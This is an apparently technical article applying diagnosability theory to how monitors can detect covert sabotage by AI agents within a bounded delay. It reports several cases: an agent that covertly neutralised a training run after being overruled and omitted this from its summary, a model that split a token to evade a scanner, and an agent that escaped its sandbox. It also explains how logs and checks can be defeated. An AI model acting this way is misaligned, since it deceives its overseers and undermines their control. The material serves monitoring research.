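# Detecting covert sabotage by AI agents within a bounded delay: what diagnosability theory can and cannot guarantee

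## Covert sabotage and the idea of a detection bound

Diagnosability is a concept from control engineering. A system is diagnosable if an observer who sees only part of its activity can always tell, within a fixed number of further steps, that a particular unseen event has happened. In the engineering literature, the unseen event is usually a fault, such as a valve sticking shut. The mathematics applies to any system whose possible behaviour someone can write down step by step, which makes it a candidate for judging monitors of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a code editor or a browser. For an agent, the unseen event is a harmful act missing from the log, which is the sequence of entries the monitor receives. The detection bound is the number of steps within which the monitor must be certain that the act happened.

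No published work seems to have applied the whole classical theory to sabotage by AI agents. The definitions and theorems come from engineering, and anyone applying them to agents has to invent the examples.

### What counts as covert sabotage

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes assessments of the dangers its own systems pose. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) defines sabotage as an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation autonomously using that access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The definition applies regardless of motive, so a model that alters the results of safety research commits sabotage whether it does so in pursuit of a dangerous goal or by mistake. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which a person's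 harmful intent is central. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) calls the threat "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", but this section uses "sabotage" because it is shorter and more descriptive.

The February edition describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. One is targeted sabotage of safety research, in which a model plants a very damaging bug or tampers with a few experiments to reverse their results. Anyone who saw such an act would recognise it as misconduct, but it happens so rarely that it could go unobserved. Another pathway is the code backdoor, a security hole that later AI models would find easily but human engineers would not. Anthropic rates both as low in frequency and high in complexity, and a theory about a single hidden event fits them well. The theory is a poor fit for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model repeatedly does slightly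 poor work, such as writing a needlessly slow script one day and pursuing an unpromising idea the next, because there is no single event for a monitor to detect.

Sabotage is covert when the work still looks normal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes covert sabotage as "a model secretly changing the work itself" when it could have refused or raised the matter with someone. In the paper's simulated scenario, Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent in a fictional AI laboratory. The team planned a training run to remove certain introspection-related internal representations from another model. The agent objected, but the project lead overruled it and restricted its posting rights. The agent then found in the training code that the job would load a cached file of vectors, if one existed, without comparing it to the approved set.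 It planted a file of the right shape filled with zeros.

The job then ran for three hours, finished without errors, saved its checkpoint and logged a success, but it had removed nothing because the vectors were zeros. The agent's summary mentioned stable training loss but not the swap. The agent admitted the swap only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved vectors. The only other trace was in the diagnostic probes, which measure the representations in question. Their readings had stayed nearly flat, as they would if the vectors were zero. A monitor could have detected the swap sooner from these readings only if it received them and could compare them with what an honest run would have produced.

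Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the run covertly in 11 trials and interfered openly in 8. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, by making an unauthorised backup. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 trials, though all of them sometimes blocked or changed the run and told the team. These counts are a poor guide to how often covert sabotage would happen in practice, because the researchers were looking for scenarios that provoke failures and had tuned this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 trials. The results do show that a current kind of agent with ordinary tools can commit covert sabotage and leave the usual records. Anthropic has also reported "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions of its Claude Mythos Preview.

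### Why the delay matters

A monitor that reads the log after a harmful act can only shorten the time in which the damage spreads, and much of the case for such monitoring depends on this. Anthropic expects that most of the harm from targeted sabotage could be reversed "if caught reasonably quickly", and that most pathways to catastrophe need at least a few days to become irreversible. Meanwhile, the damage may compound. Anthropic describes a model that misstates research results a little at a time, until its developers trust a safeguard that the model later exploits. The tolerable delay will therefore differ from act to act, and in its August assessment Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats.

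Anthropic argues that catching even a low percentage of targeted sabotage attempts would probably be enough, because one discovery would set off a search for the rest. This argument works if the model tries repeatedly, but it is weaker for an act that the model needs to commit only once. Anthropic acknowledges in the same assessment that a single successful launch of an unmonitored copy of the model on the company's own machines could have serious consequences. A detection bound is a stricter standard because it requires the monitor to recognise every occurrence of the act, including the first, within a stated number of steps. To apply this standard, someone must first write down everything the agent can do.

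Long delays can also occur because nobody has read the relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. This was not sabotage in the sense above, since the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access and a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The fourth dated from January, but the company found it only in August, about seven months later, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of some 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe. Diagnosability theory concerns only the delay that remains when a monitor reads each entry as it arrives and still cannot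 tell what happened.

### Events, runs and logs

Reasoning about that delay requires a precise description of what the agent can do and what the monitor can see. The basic unit is the event, a single step with no duration, such as opening a file or sending a message. A run is one possible sequence of events.

Suppose an agent can open and close a file of passwords as often as it likes. A finite automaton represents this with a finite set of states and labelled arrows between them. Here the states are *shut* and *open*. An arrow labelled "open" leads from *shut* to *open*, and an arrow labelled "close" leads back. A run is any path along the arrows from the starting state, *shut*. This automaton has infinitely many runs, but "open, open" is not one of them, because no arrow labelled "open" leaves the state *open*.

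Now suppose the agent can also commit a harmful act, copying a password while the file is open. Copying takes the agent to a third state, *copied*, from which "close" also leads to *shut*. Suppose the system logs each opening and closing of the file but not the copying, so that opening and closing are observable events and copying is unobservable.

The step from a run to its log is an operation that engineers call projection. It erases the unobservable events and keeps the others in their order. Writing *P* for the projection, *s* for a run and *e* for one further event, the whole operation comes down to a starting rule, that *P* of the empty run is the empty log, and a rule for each new event:

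- *P*(*s e*) = *P*(*s*) *e* if *e* is observable;
- *P*(*s e*) = *P*(*s*) if *e* is unobservable.

The projection maps the run "open, copy, close" to the log "open, close". The innocent run "open, close" produces the same log. Runs that produce the same log are indistinguishable, so a monitor whose only evidence is the log cannot tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

### When detection fails

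In the password example, waiting does not help. Both runs end in the state *shut*, so anything the agent can do after one it can also do after the other, and the two logs can keep matching for as long as the agent works. In other systems, a harmful run and a harmless run may leave the same log for a few steps before the logs diverge permanently, so the monitor can still detect the harm after a delay.

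Detection within n steps of a harmful act fails exactly when some harmful run and some harmless run still have the same log more than n steps after the act. If such a pair exists for every n, the system is not diagnosable.

A monitor can catch every harmful run by the limit without false alarms exactly when, by then, the log of every harmful run differs from the log of every harmless run. If a harmful run and a harmless run still have the same log at the limit, the monitor must give both the same verdict, so it either raises a false alarm on the harmless run or misses the harmful one. Conversely, if the logs always differ by the limit, a monitor can check at each new entry whether any harmless run could have produced the log so far, and raise the alarm when none could. This monitor never raises a false alarm and catches every harmful run by the limit, provided that the automaton contains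 every run the agent is capable of.

Diagnosability theory took shape in the 1990s as a branch of the study of discrete event systems, which change in separate steps. Feng Lin (1994), in *Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems and Its Applications*, considered the diagnosis of systems both in normal operation and under test. A year later Meera Sampath and colleagues (1995), in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, gave the bounded-delay definition that most later work builds on. Their motivating case was heating, ventilation and air-conditioning plants, where an engineer must infer a fault such as a stuck valve using only the order of the controller's commands and a few sensor readings.

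Unlike a valve that sticks, an agent might choose its harmful act because the log would not show it. The detection bound still covers this case, because it has to hold for every harmful run in the model, however unlikely, including the one a clever saboteur would pick. It cannot cover a trick that the model's author never thought of.

### A coding agent, worked by hand

In a small invented example, a coding agent works in rounds. In each round it edits code, runs the tests and files a report. An integrity check then compares the finished program with a clean build from the reviewed source and records the result. In an honest round, the log contains *edit*, *test*, *report*, *ok*, and the agent moves from state 0 through states 1, 2 and 3 and back to 0.

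In state 1, just after an edit, the agent can also add a backdoor to the script that builds the program. This harmful act, *f*, does not appear in the log and takes the agent to state 1', where the prime marks that the tampering has happened. The tests do not exercise the backdoor and the report does not mention it, so *test* and *report* follow as usual. Then the integrity check fails, and the log shows *bad*. The agent starts another round with the backdoor still in place.

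```
0  --edit-->  1   --test-->  2   --report-->  3   --ok-->   0
              1   --f-->     1'
1' --test-->  2'  --report-->  3'  --bad-->  0'  --edit-->  1'
```

Suppose the agent commits *f* in its first round, and compare the log with the log of a first round without *f*.

| Events since *f* | Log with *f* | Log without *f* | States that fit the log with *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | edit | edit | 1 or 1' |
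| 1 | edit, test | edit, test | 2 or 2' |
| 2 | edit, test, report | edit, test, report | 3 or 3' |
| 3 | edit, test, report, bad | edit, test, report, ok | 0' only |

Two events after *f*, the monitor still has a log that an honest agent could have produced, so an alarm at that point would be a guess. The third event is *bad*. Only state 3' has an arrow labelled *bad*, and the only way from the unprimed states to the primed ones is *f*, so the harmful act must have happened.

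If *f* comes in a later round, the log begins with some number of complete honest rounds, and the same comparison applies after them. Three events is therefore the smallest bound that holds for every harmful run of this agent. The monitor still becomes uncertain again in every honest round. An *ok* shows that the agent has not committed *f* so far, but after the next *edit* the agent could have committed *f* unseen. Diagnosability allows this because it requires the monitor to eventually reach certainty only if *f* has occurred.

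The bound of three counts events, so the delay in actual time depends on how often the integrity check runs. If the check runs within a minute of each report, the monitor will detect the backdoor almost at once. If it runs once a week, the same bound could leave the backdoor in place for a week, which may be longer than the minimum of a few days that Anthropic gives for most pathways to become irreversible.

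## Modelling the agent and what its monitor can see

The coding agent in the worked example has eight states, few enough to draw by hand. An agent with a shell, a file system, a test suite and a network connection has far too many, so anyone who wants to judge its monitor has to assemble the automaton from smaller ones. Engineers had the same problem with buildings and power plants. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) describes a procedure in which they write a small automaton for each component, join the automata by a fixed rule, and then add what the sensors would show.

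### Building the automaton from components

Their simplest example is a heating system with a pump, a valve and a controller. The valve can stick open or closed, and the pump can fail on or off. Each component's automaton includes its failures as unobservable events alongside its normal behaviour. The controller's automaton contains the commands that open and close the valve and start and stop the pump.

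Synchronous composition joins the component models into one. A state of the whole system lists one state for each component. An event that two components share, such as the command to open the valve, can happen only when both are in a state that allows it, and then both move together. An event that belongs to one component, such as the valve sticking, moves only that component. The modeller then discards any combination of states that no run can reach.

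The heating system has a pressure sensor on the pump and a flow sensor for the valve, and a table gives their readings in every joint state. When the pump is running, the sensors show pressure and flow if the valve is open, but pressure and no flow if it is stuck closed. Sampath and colleagues attach these readings to the events. Each command becomes a log entry that also gives the readings just after it. If a hidden event changes the readings, a visible entry recording the change follows it; otherwise, the log shows nothing. A valve that sticks shut while the pump is off therefore leaves no trace at the time. The log shows evidence of the fault when the controller next orders the valve open and starts the pump, because the sensors then show pressure but no flow.

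The coding agent can also be divided into components. This invented version has three: the agent itself, the script that builds the program, and the integrity check.

```
agent         a0 --edit--> a1 --test--> a2 --report--> a3
              a3 --ok or bad--> a0
              a1 --f--> a1

build script  clean --f--> tampered
              clean --ok--> clean
              tampered --bad--> tampered

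check         idle --report--> running --ok or bad--> idle
```

The agent and the script share the harmful act *f*, so it can happen only when the agent has just made an edit and the script is still clean. The script also takes part in *ok* and *bad*, so the result of the check depends on what the script contains. The components allow 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of states, but only eight are reachable, because the check is running exactly when the agent is waiting for its result. Those eight form the same automaton as the hand-drawn one, whose primed states are those in which the script has been tampered with.

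Modelling components separately makes it easier to consider what else each could do. Sampath and colleagues treat a sensor that can fail as another component, with normal and failed states. Suppose the agent can switch off the integrity check without leaving a log entry, and the check then writes *ok* whatever the script contains. The check's automaton needs an extra state, and the model needs two kinds of pass, real and empty, that produce the same log entry. The agent can now switch off the check and tamper with the script, and its log will look like an honest agent's for as long as it works. The three-event bound no longer holds, even though the agent's coding has not changed.

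### Choosing the events and naming the harmful act

The modeller also has to decide how much activity counts as one event. In the example, *edit* covers any change to the source code, which is fine if the only question is whether the build script is clean. That event would be too coarse for an agent that can do harm by combining several harmless-looking edits.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. An AI model that could work for very long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the machinery that scored them. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access, and blocked the attempt. The AI model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the whole token never appeared in what the scanner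 checked.

If each event is a single piece of text written to a file, neither fragment is a harmful act. The automaton needs separate states for no fragments, one fragment and both, so that the modeller can label the event that joins them *f*. A monitor that judges each action alone has no record of earlier fragments. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done so far in the session.

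### What the monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic receive

Which events reach the log depends on the tools a company has built. According to the technology news site IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents receives the user, developer and assistant messages, the agent's tool calls, and its chains of thought, which are the reasoning an AI model writes out as it works. The monitor reads these after the agent has acted. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) adds activation probes, which read a model's internal activity rather than text. The levels above the probes are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

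Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined how much of this activity OpenAI was monitoring in July. According to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, the estimates were that OpenAI monitored 99.2% of internal traffic in Codex, its coding agent, and roughly 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that reached its stronger models through a programming interface.

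Anthropic's coverage was lower at the start of the year. Its February *Risk Report* describes an AI supervisor that ran on at least 10% of its coding agent's code edits and shell commands, for more than 90% of employees. Some of the remaining employees had opted out because they worked with user data that the supervisor could not yet protect. The supervisor produced about 10,000 alerts a week. Other AI models filtered and summarised these alerts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

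By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges a gap in the monitoring of its safety and capability tests. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

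The supervisor samples the agent's actions. When it checks one, it also reads every earlier action in the trajectory, so it can still see actions it skipped. But it could skip any number of actions in a row, and the automaton has to include runs in which it does. In those runs the log stays empty for as long as the skipping lasts, so no bound on detection delay can be guaranteed, even though long gaps are improbable.

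A log may also contain less than the system's design implies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and logging. Anyone who had modelled that system from its intended design would have wrongly classed the contractors' conversations as observable, and the mistake would be the same for traffic from agents.

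Even a complete record of tool calls can leave out what the calls do. If an agent runs a test program, the log might contain the command but not the connections that the program opens. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to monitor an AI model's thinking, actions and network activity together. An automaton that models the agent should treat the command and the connection as separate events, and mark each as observable only if something records it.

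A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought can learn a great deal. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, wrote openly in its reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner. But a guarantee cannot rest on chains of thought unless something forces the reasoning to match the agent's actions. Otherwise, the modeller has to let the agent write any text at any point, so a harmful run and a harmless run can contain the same reasoning. The result of an integrity check is better evidence for a guarantee, provided the agent cannot influence the check.

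### When a verdict carries over to the real system

No automaton of a working agent will be exactly right. Whether that matters depends on whether it has too many runs or too few.

Let *R* be the set of runs the real system can produce, and *M* the set of runs in the automaton. Suppose that *M* contains every run in *R*, and that the automaton labels the same events as harmful and gives each run the log that the real system would give it. As before, the bound *n* fails if a harmful run and a harmless run still have the same log *n* steps after the harmful act.

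If the automaton is diagnosable with bound *n*, no such pair exists in *M*. Any such pair in *R* would also be a pair in *M*, because *M* contains both of its runs. So no such pair exists in *R* either, and the real system is also diagnosable with bound *n*.

The condition on the log can be weaker. The verdict still holds if the real log records everything in the automaton's log and more, since the monitor can ignore the extra entries. But if the real log leaves out some of the automaton's entries, two runs that looked different in the automaton may look the same in practice, and the argument fails.

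Runs that end need separate treatment. Suppose a user can close the coding agent's session just after the tests, and that no integrity check follows. If the agent has tampered with the script, the log contains only *edit* and *test*, in that order. The run ends before three events have followed *f*, so it does not formally violate the bound of three, but the monitor never detects the backdoor. The usual remedy is to extend every finished run with an *end* event followed by an *idle* event that repeats for ever. The tampered run and an honest run that stops at the same point then have matching logs of unlimited length, so the automaton is correctly classified as undiagnosable. Running the integrity check whenever a session closes would solve the problem in this example.

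A positive verdict proves nothing about real runs that the automaton leaves out. It might leave out a harmful run in which the agent alters the reviewed source that the integrity check uses for comparison, so that a tampered build passes. Leaving out a harmless run can do as much damage. If an ordinary compiler update sometimes makes a build differ from the clean one even when the agent hasn't tampered with it, *bad* no longer proves tampering, and a monitor built from the automaton will raise false alarms.

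Such an omission could easily have happened with Anthropic's security tests. A misconfiguration let Claude models reach real outside systems, but an automaton drawn from the intended design would have had no arrow for connecting to an outside machine. When Anthropic later searched transcripts of its recent tests, it found other misconfigurations that its models had used, though none had led to the compromise of a system outside the test environment. The company now recommends checking the configuration before every evaluation of this kind.

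If the automaton gets a negative verdict, someone has to examine the pair of runs that caused it, because the real system may be unable to produce them. If it can produce both, the real system fails the test too, however inaccurate the rest of the automaton is.

Modellers can therefore simplify an automaton safely by merging several states into one and keeping all their arrows. Ten components with five states each have nearly ten million combinations, and real components such as file systems have far more than five states. Merging can add runs but can never remove any, so a positive verdict on the merged automaton still applies to the original. Too much merging, however, adds so many false runs that the verdict turns negative. Merging also allows a finite automaton to represent an agent whose files and conversation history keep growing, although systems with unbounded memory raise other difficulties.

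### Agents that choose the worst run

In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers an AI model that cannot risk discovery and so does nothing, or acts only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months after its public release. The company thinks it very unlikely that a model at or below the current frontier would have reached this point without earlier failures that gave some warning.

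A detection bound does not depend on that estimate, because it covers the run a clever saboteur would pick. The automaton can therefore leave out the agent's motives, but it has to include everything the agent could do.

Building the automaton from what the agent usually does, or from what its instructions allow, is therefore a mistake. OpenAI gives an example from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had told its long-running agent to post results only to Slack, but the agent followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. The sandbox, a restricted computing environment, should have stopped it, but after about an hour the agent found a vulnerability and made the submission. An automaton that left out this run because of OpenAI's instruction or the sandbox would have been wrong.

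The cautious modelling choice is to let the agent make any tool call at any time, with any content. This covers almost everything the agent could do through its tools, but it also adds many harmless runs, any of which might produce the same log as a harmful one. Suppose honest coding agents may change the build settings, and the integrity check then reports *bad* because the clean build still uses the old settings. If they may do this in every round, an honest agent can produce the same log as one that has planted a backdoor, for as long as it works. Detection then no longer has a bounded delay, only because honest agents have more freedom, since the harmful act and the log entries are the same as before.

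Covering a strategic agent therefore conflicts with getting a positive verdict. Deleting transitions from the automaton resolves this conflict only if the real system can't make them either. A modeller can justify leaving out network connections if someone has verified that the machine has no route to the network, or leaving out changes to the build script if the agent's account has no permission to write to it. Both justifications depend on a control outside the agent, so the verdict is only as reliable as that control.

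### Learning the automaton from recorded runs

Writing an automaton by hand is slow, so a company with millions of agent transcripts might hope to extract one from them. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues did this in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) for twelve public datasets, including runs of coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents. They first reduced each message to a short activity label, such as the name of the tool the agent called. Each dataset had between 6 and 42 different labels.

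The method then puts all the label sequences into a tree, in which sequences share a branch until they diverge. Next, it merges all points in the tree that follow the same label, so that, for example, every point just after a *search* becomes one state. This produces loops, because an agent that searches, edits and searches again returns to the state it was in after the first search. Finally, the method drops any arrow that appears exactly once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. The finished automata have one state for each label plus a starting state, for a total of between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

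These automata described ordinary behaviour well, following nearly every step of recorded runs held back for testing. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, one automaton built from the runs of four language models could fully follow the runs of all four. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that, within such tasks, the tools and surrounding software shape the structure of a run more than the language model does. This is encouraging for component modelling, since the tools are the part a modeller can inspect.

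However, the method has a basic limitation for diagnosability, because it learns from logs and the harmful act is not logged. Applied to the invented coding agent, it would produce six states, one for the start and one each for *edit*, *test*, *report*, *ok* and *bad*, with no arrow for *f*. The modeller could add *f* by hand after *edit*. But the automaton's state records only the last label, so at *test* it no longer shows whether the script was tampered with. The model would then include runs in which a tampered script passes every check, and the bound of three would fail only because of how the automaton is built.

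The automaton would also have too few runs. If the data contained a single tampered run, and that run stopped at the failed check, the last step of the method would treat the arrow from *report* to *bad* as a one-off digression and delete it, even though it is the only evidence of sabotage in the data.

More data helps only up to a point. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to see every arrow at least once. If there are *r* arrows, each appears in a run with probability at least *p*, and the acceptable chance of missing one is *δ*, then the number of runs *N* should satisfy

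*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*δ*).

For SWE-agent, a system in which a language model fixes reported software problems, the researchers entered 51 arrows, a minimum probability of about 1% and a 5% chance of missing something into the formula, which gave about 693 runs. An arrow that appears in one run in 10,000 would be absent from a sample that size about 93% of the time. Seeing it with the same assurance would take about 69,000 runs. The formula also assumes that runs are independent draws from a fixed pattern of behaviour, an assumption that an agent waiting for a rare opportunity would violate.

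Recorded runs show what the agent did but never what it cannot do, so even an unlimited number of them would not reveal the true automaton. Cho and colleagues cite a classical result in learning theory that such positive examples alone are not enough to identify the system that produced them. Their method recovers which activities directly followed which others in the data, and they claim no more than that. In their tests, the automata rejected every randomly generated sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real sequences. This strictness helps in predicting an agent's next step, but the agent might produce some of the rejected sequences if it had a reason to.

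Cho and colleagues also used the automata to monitor runs in progress, by giving each arrow a probability and looking for unusual runs. On SWE-agent, the monitor tended to rank failing runs above passing ones well before the runs were complete, and it did better than a baseline that flags every run. Someone must still choose a threshold for raising the alarm, and any threshold may miss some failures or flag some successful runs, whereas diagnosability allows neither mistake. The failures were also unsuccessful attempts at a task, but an agent that commits sabotage may still complete its task.

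Learned automata can also go out of date when the AI model changes. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox. Their successor spent an hour looking for a way out. An automaton learned from the earlier models' runs would have had no transitions for that search.

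## Stating what must be detected and by when

An automaton describes what an agent can do and what gets logged. To judge a monitor, we must also state what it has to detect and how long it may take. Choices that seem minor, such as whether an unlogged step counts towards the deadline, can change the verdict on the same agent.

### The 1995 definition

The definition that Sampath and colleagues published in 1995 covers several types of fault at once. Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, restate it for a single fault, which is enough for the coding agent. In slightly simplified notation, a system is diagnosable if

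(∃*n*) (∀*s* ∈ Ψ(*f*)) (∀*t* ∈ *L*/*s*) [ |*t*| ≥ *n* ⇒ *D* ],

where *D* is the condition that every run *w* in *L* with *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*) contains *f*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *L* is the set of runs the automaton can produce, including runs that stop partway through a round.
- Ψ(*f*) is the set of runs whose last event is the harmful act, and *s* is any one of them.
- *L*/*s* is the set of possible continuations of *s*. One such continuation is *t*, and |*t*| is the number of events in it.
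- *P* is the projection, so *P*(*st*) is the log of *s* followed by *t*.
- ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies".

The definition requires a number *n* such that, once *n* or more events have followed a harmful act, every run that fits the log contains a harmful act. It also assumes that every run can continue and that the automaton has no silent loops (cycles of unobservable events). An AI agent can easily violate both assumptions.

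For a fixed bound, the modeller chooses a number *K* and requires

(∀*s* ∈ Ψ(*f*)) (∀*t* ∈ *L*/*s*) [ |*t*| ≥ *K* ⇒ *D* ].

If this holds for one *K*, it holds for every larger *K*, so the number worth finding is the smallest.

The smallest *K* for the coding agent is 3 because, in the event-by-event comparison, *D* fails when *t* is *test*, *report*, and holds once *t* includes *bad*.

No hidden act can be detected with a delay bound of 0. The run is harmless until the first *f*, and *f* adds nothing to the log, so the log immediately after *f* is the same as that of a harmless run. The monitor needs at least one more event to detect *f*.

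Published bounds can differ by one because they follow different counting conventions. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (Zhang, 2021) requires certainty only when more than *k* events have followed the fault, so the coding agent's least *k* is 2. Using a bound from a paper or software tool correctly requires knowing which convention it follows.

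### The monitor that the definition guarantees

The definition of diagnosability concerns runs and logs. A theorem in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) connects it to monitors, where a monitor is any rule that assigns 1 (alarm) or 0 (no alarm) to each possible log. By this theorem, a system is diagnosable with bound *K* exactly when some monitor gives 1 whenever a harmful act occurred at least *K* steps ago and 0 whenever the run so far is harmless.

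The theorem formalizes the earlier argument that a monitor must give the same verdict to two runs with the same log. The monitor that works outputs 1 exactly when every run consistent with the log contains *f*.

Bollig's monitor receives an observation, possibly blank, at every step, whereas the 1995 projection erases unobservable steps. The equivalence holds in both settings because the argument uses only the verdict's dependence on what the monitor receives. Cassez (2009), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, erases unobservable events and defines a diagnosable system directly as one that has such a monitor. He also points out that his definition does not constrain the monitor on harmful runs before the deadline, so it may raise an alarm, withdraw it, and raise it again in time.

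The theorem assumes that the monitor remembers the whole log. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) proves the same equivalence with the requirement written as a formula about what the monitor knows, and gives an example in which memory is essential. In the example, a harmful step produces a blank that no harmless run contains, and everything after it looks normal. A monitor that remembers the blank remains certain that harm occurred, but one that looks only at the latest observation loses the evidence at the next step. An AI reviewer that reads only the most recent part of a long transcript could fail in the same way.

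A bound on detection delay also lets the monitor confirm that an agent's older actions were harmless. Bollig proves that, for a single monitor, detecting harm within *K* steps is equivalent to being able to confirm, at any point in a harmless run, that nothing harmful had happened as of *K* steps earlier. When an honest coding agent has just filed its report, the monitor can rule out a backdoor planted three or more events ago, but not one planted two events ago. This may matter more than the alarm to someone deciding whether to use last week's work.

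### Eventual detection and a fixed deadline

In the 1995 definition, *n* comes before *s*, so a single number has to work for every harmful run. Yoo and Garcia, in *Event Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Uniformly and Nonuniformly Bounded Diagnosis Delays*, consider what happens when the order changes to

(∀*s* ∈ Ψ(*f*)) (∃*n*) (∀*t* ∈ *L*/*s*) [ |*t*| ≥ *n* ⇒ *D* ].

Now each harmful run may have its own detection delay. The monitor still detects every harmful act eventually, but there may be no single deadline that covers them all.

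For finite automata the two versions are equivalent. The monitor's remaining delay depends only on the agent's current state and on the states that harmless runs with the same log could have reached. A finite automaton has finitely many such combinations, so the longest delay among them is a bound for every run. Yoo and Garcia show that the delay is at most the square of the number of states. For the eight-state coding agent this gives 64 events, compared with an actual bound of 3.

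The equivalence can fail if the agent has unlimited memory. Engineers often model such systems with Petri nets, in which events add tokens to places or remove them, and the number of tokens may grow without limit. *A New Approach for Diagnosability Analysis of Petri Nets Using Verifier Nets* (Cabasino, Giua and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that translates easily to an agent with a to-do list. The agent adds *k* tasks to the list and logs each one. It then silently either commits *f* or carries on honestly. After that it ticks off tasks, and the log looks the same in both cases until an entry appears that only one kind of run can produce. That entry can come at any time but must come once the list is empty.

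The monitor may therefore have to wait *k* + 1 events. It eventually detects every harmful act, but an agent can delay detection by writing a longer list first. If the software limits the list to 100 tasks, the model becomes finite and the delay is at most 101 events.

This problem may not be visible in the logs. In another of Cabasino and colleagues' examples, adding tasks and ticking them off would produce identical entries. A finite automaton can generate the same set of logs, but the delay still has no limit. The machinery that produces the runs must itself be finite, so an automaton fitted to recorded logs can hide an unbounded delay.

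The other exception comes from assumptions about what must happen in the long run. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton whose infinite runs must keep returning to certain marked states. Bollig uses one to model a system that, after an error, looks normal for some finite time and then changes its output permanently. The condition excludes the run in which the change never comes, so detection is certain, but for any proposed bound, some run takes longer.

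Someone may promise to audit the build "eventually", without setting a deadline. If the model includes this promise, the monitor will eventually detect the backdoor, but the delay has no fixed bound. If the model omits it, the automaton contains a run in which the audit never happens, so even eventual detection is not guaranteed. A fixed bound requires a limit on how often the auditor can postpone, such as ten rounds.

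All of this concerns whether the agent has committed the harmful act at least once. Counting the acts, which matters for cleaning up after an alarm, is harder, even in a finite automaton. In an example based on Yoo and Garcia's, an agent plants either one or two backdoors per release, and the log shows only the releases. After *n* releases, the monitor can confirm only *n* backdoors. If the agent has planted two each time, there are already 2*n*, and the monitor needs another *n* releases to confirm that many. The delay in detecting the first backdoor is bounded, but the delay in confirming the total grows with *n*.

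### What counts as a step

The 1995 definition counts every event after *f*, logged or not, and so does Cassez. A company might prefer to count log entries, because its monitor has access only to those.

If there are no silent loops, this changes the size of the bound but not whether one exists. Suppose the coding agent can make up to four unlogged file reads before each log entry. The monitor still needs three log entries after *f*, but the agent may take up to 15 steps to produce them. In general, if at most *m* unlogged events can occur in a row, a bound of *K* log entries becomes a bound of at most *K*(*m* + 1) events.

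The verdicts can differ when the system has a silent loop. Suppose the agent can keep reading files forever without adding to the log. If it does only that after planting the backdoor, the log stops at *edit*. If all steps count, the agent can run past any deadline while its log still matches an honest one, so the system is not diagnosable. If only log entries count, the deadline never arrives because the agent never reaches the third entry, and the system is judged diagnosable with a bound of 3. The second verdict is a poor basis for trusting the monitor, because the agent can avoid detection by adding nothing more to the log.

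Zhang's 2021 review gives an example of this mistake. Neither the fault nor the event that follows it is observable, so a 2001 test that tracks only observable events has nothing to compare and passes the system, even though the system does not meet the definition. The test's inventors assumed there were no silent loops, so the error is in applying the test where that assumption is false.

Detection also depends on whether the monitor can tell that a step has taken place. In one of Bollig's examples, the log shows *p* at every step except the harmful one, which leaves a blank. Since honest runs have no blanks, the monitor detects the harm at once. The 1995 projection removes the blank, so harmful and honest runs both produce unbroken strings of *p*, and detection is impossible. An agent whose tool calls carry serial numbers is closer to Bollig's case, because a jump from 41 to 43 shows that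 a call is missing. The gap proves harm only if no harmless call can leave the same gap.

### Runs that end after the harmful act

The 1995 definition assumes that every run can continue. If runs can end, one that ends before the deadline, like the session that closed just after the tests, cannot violate the bound.

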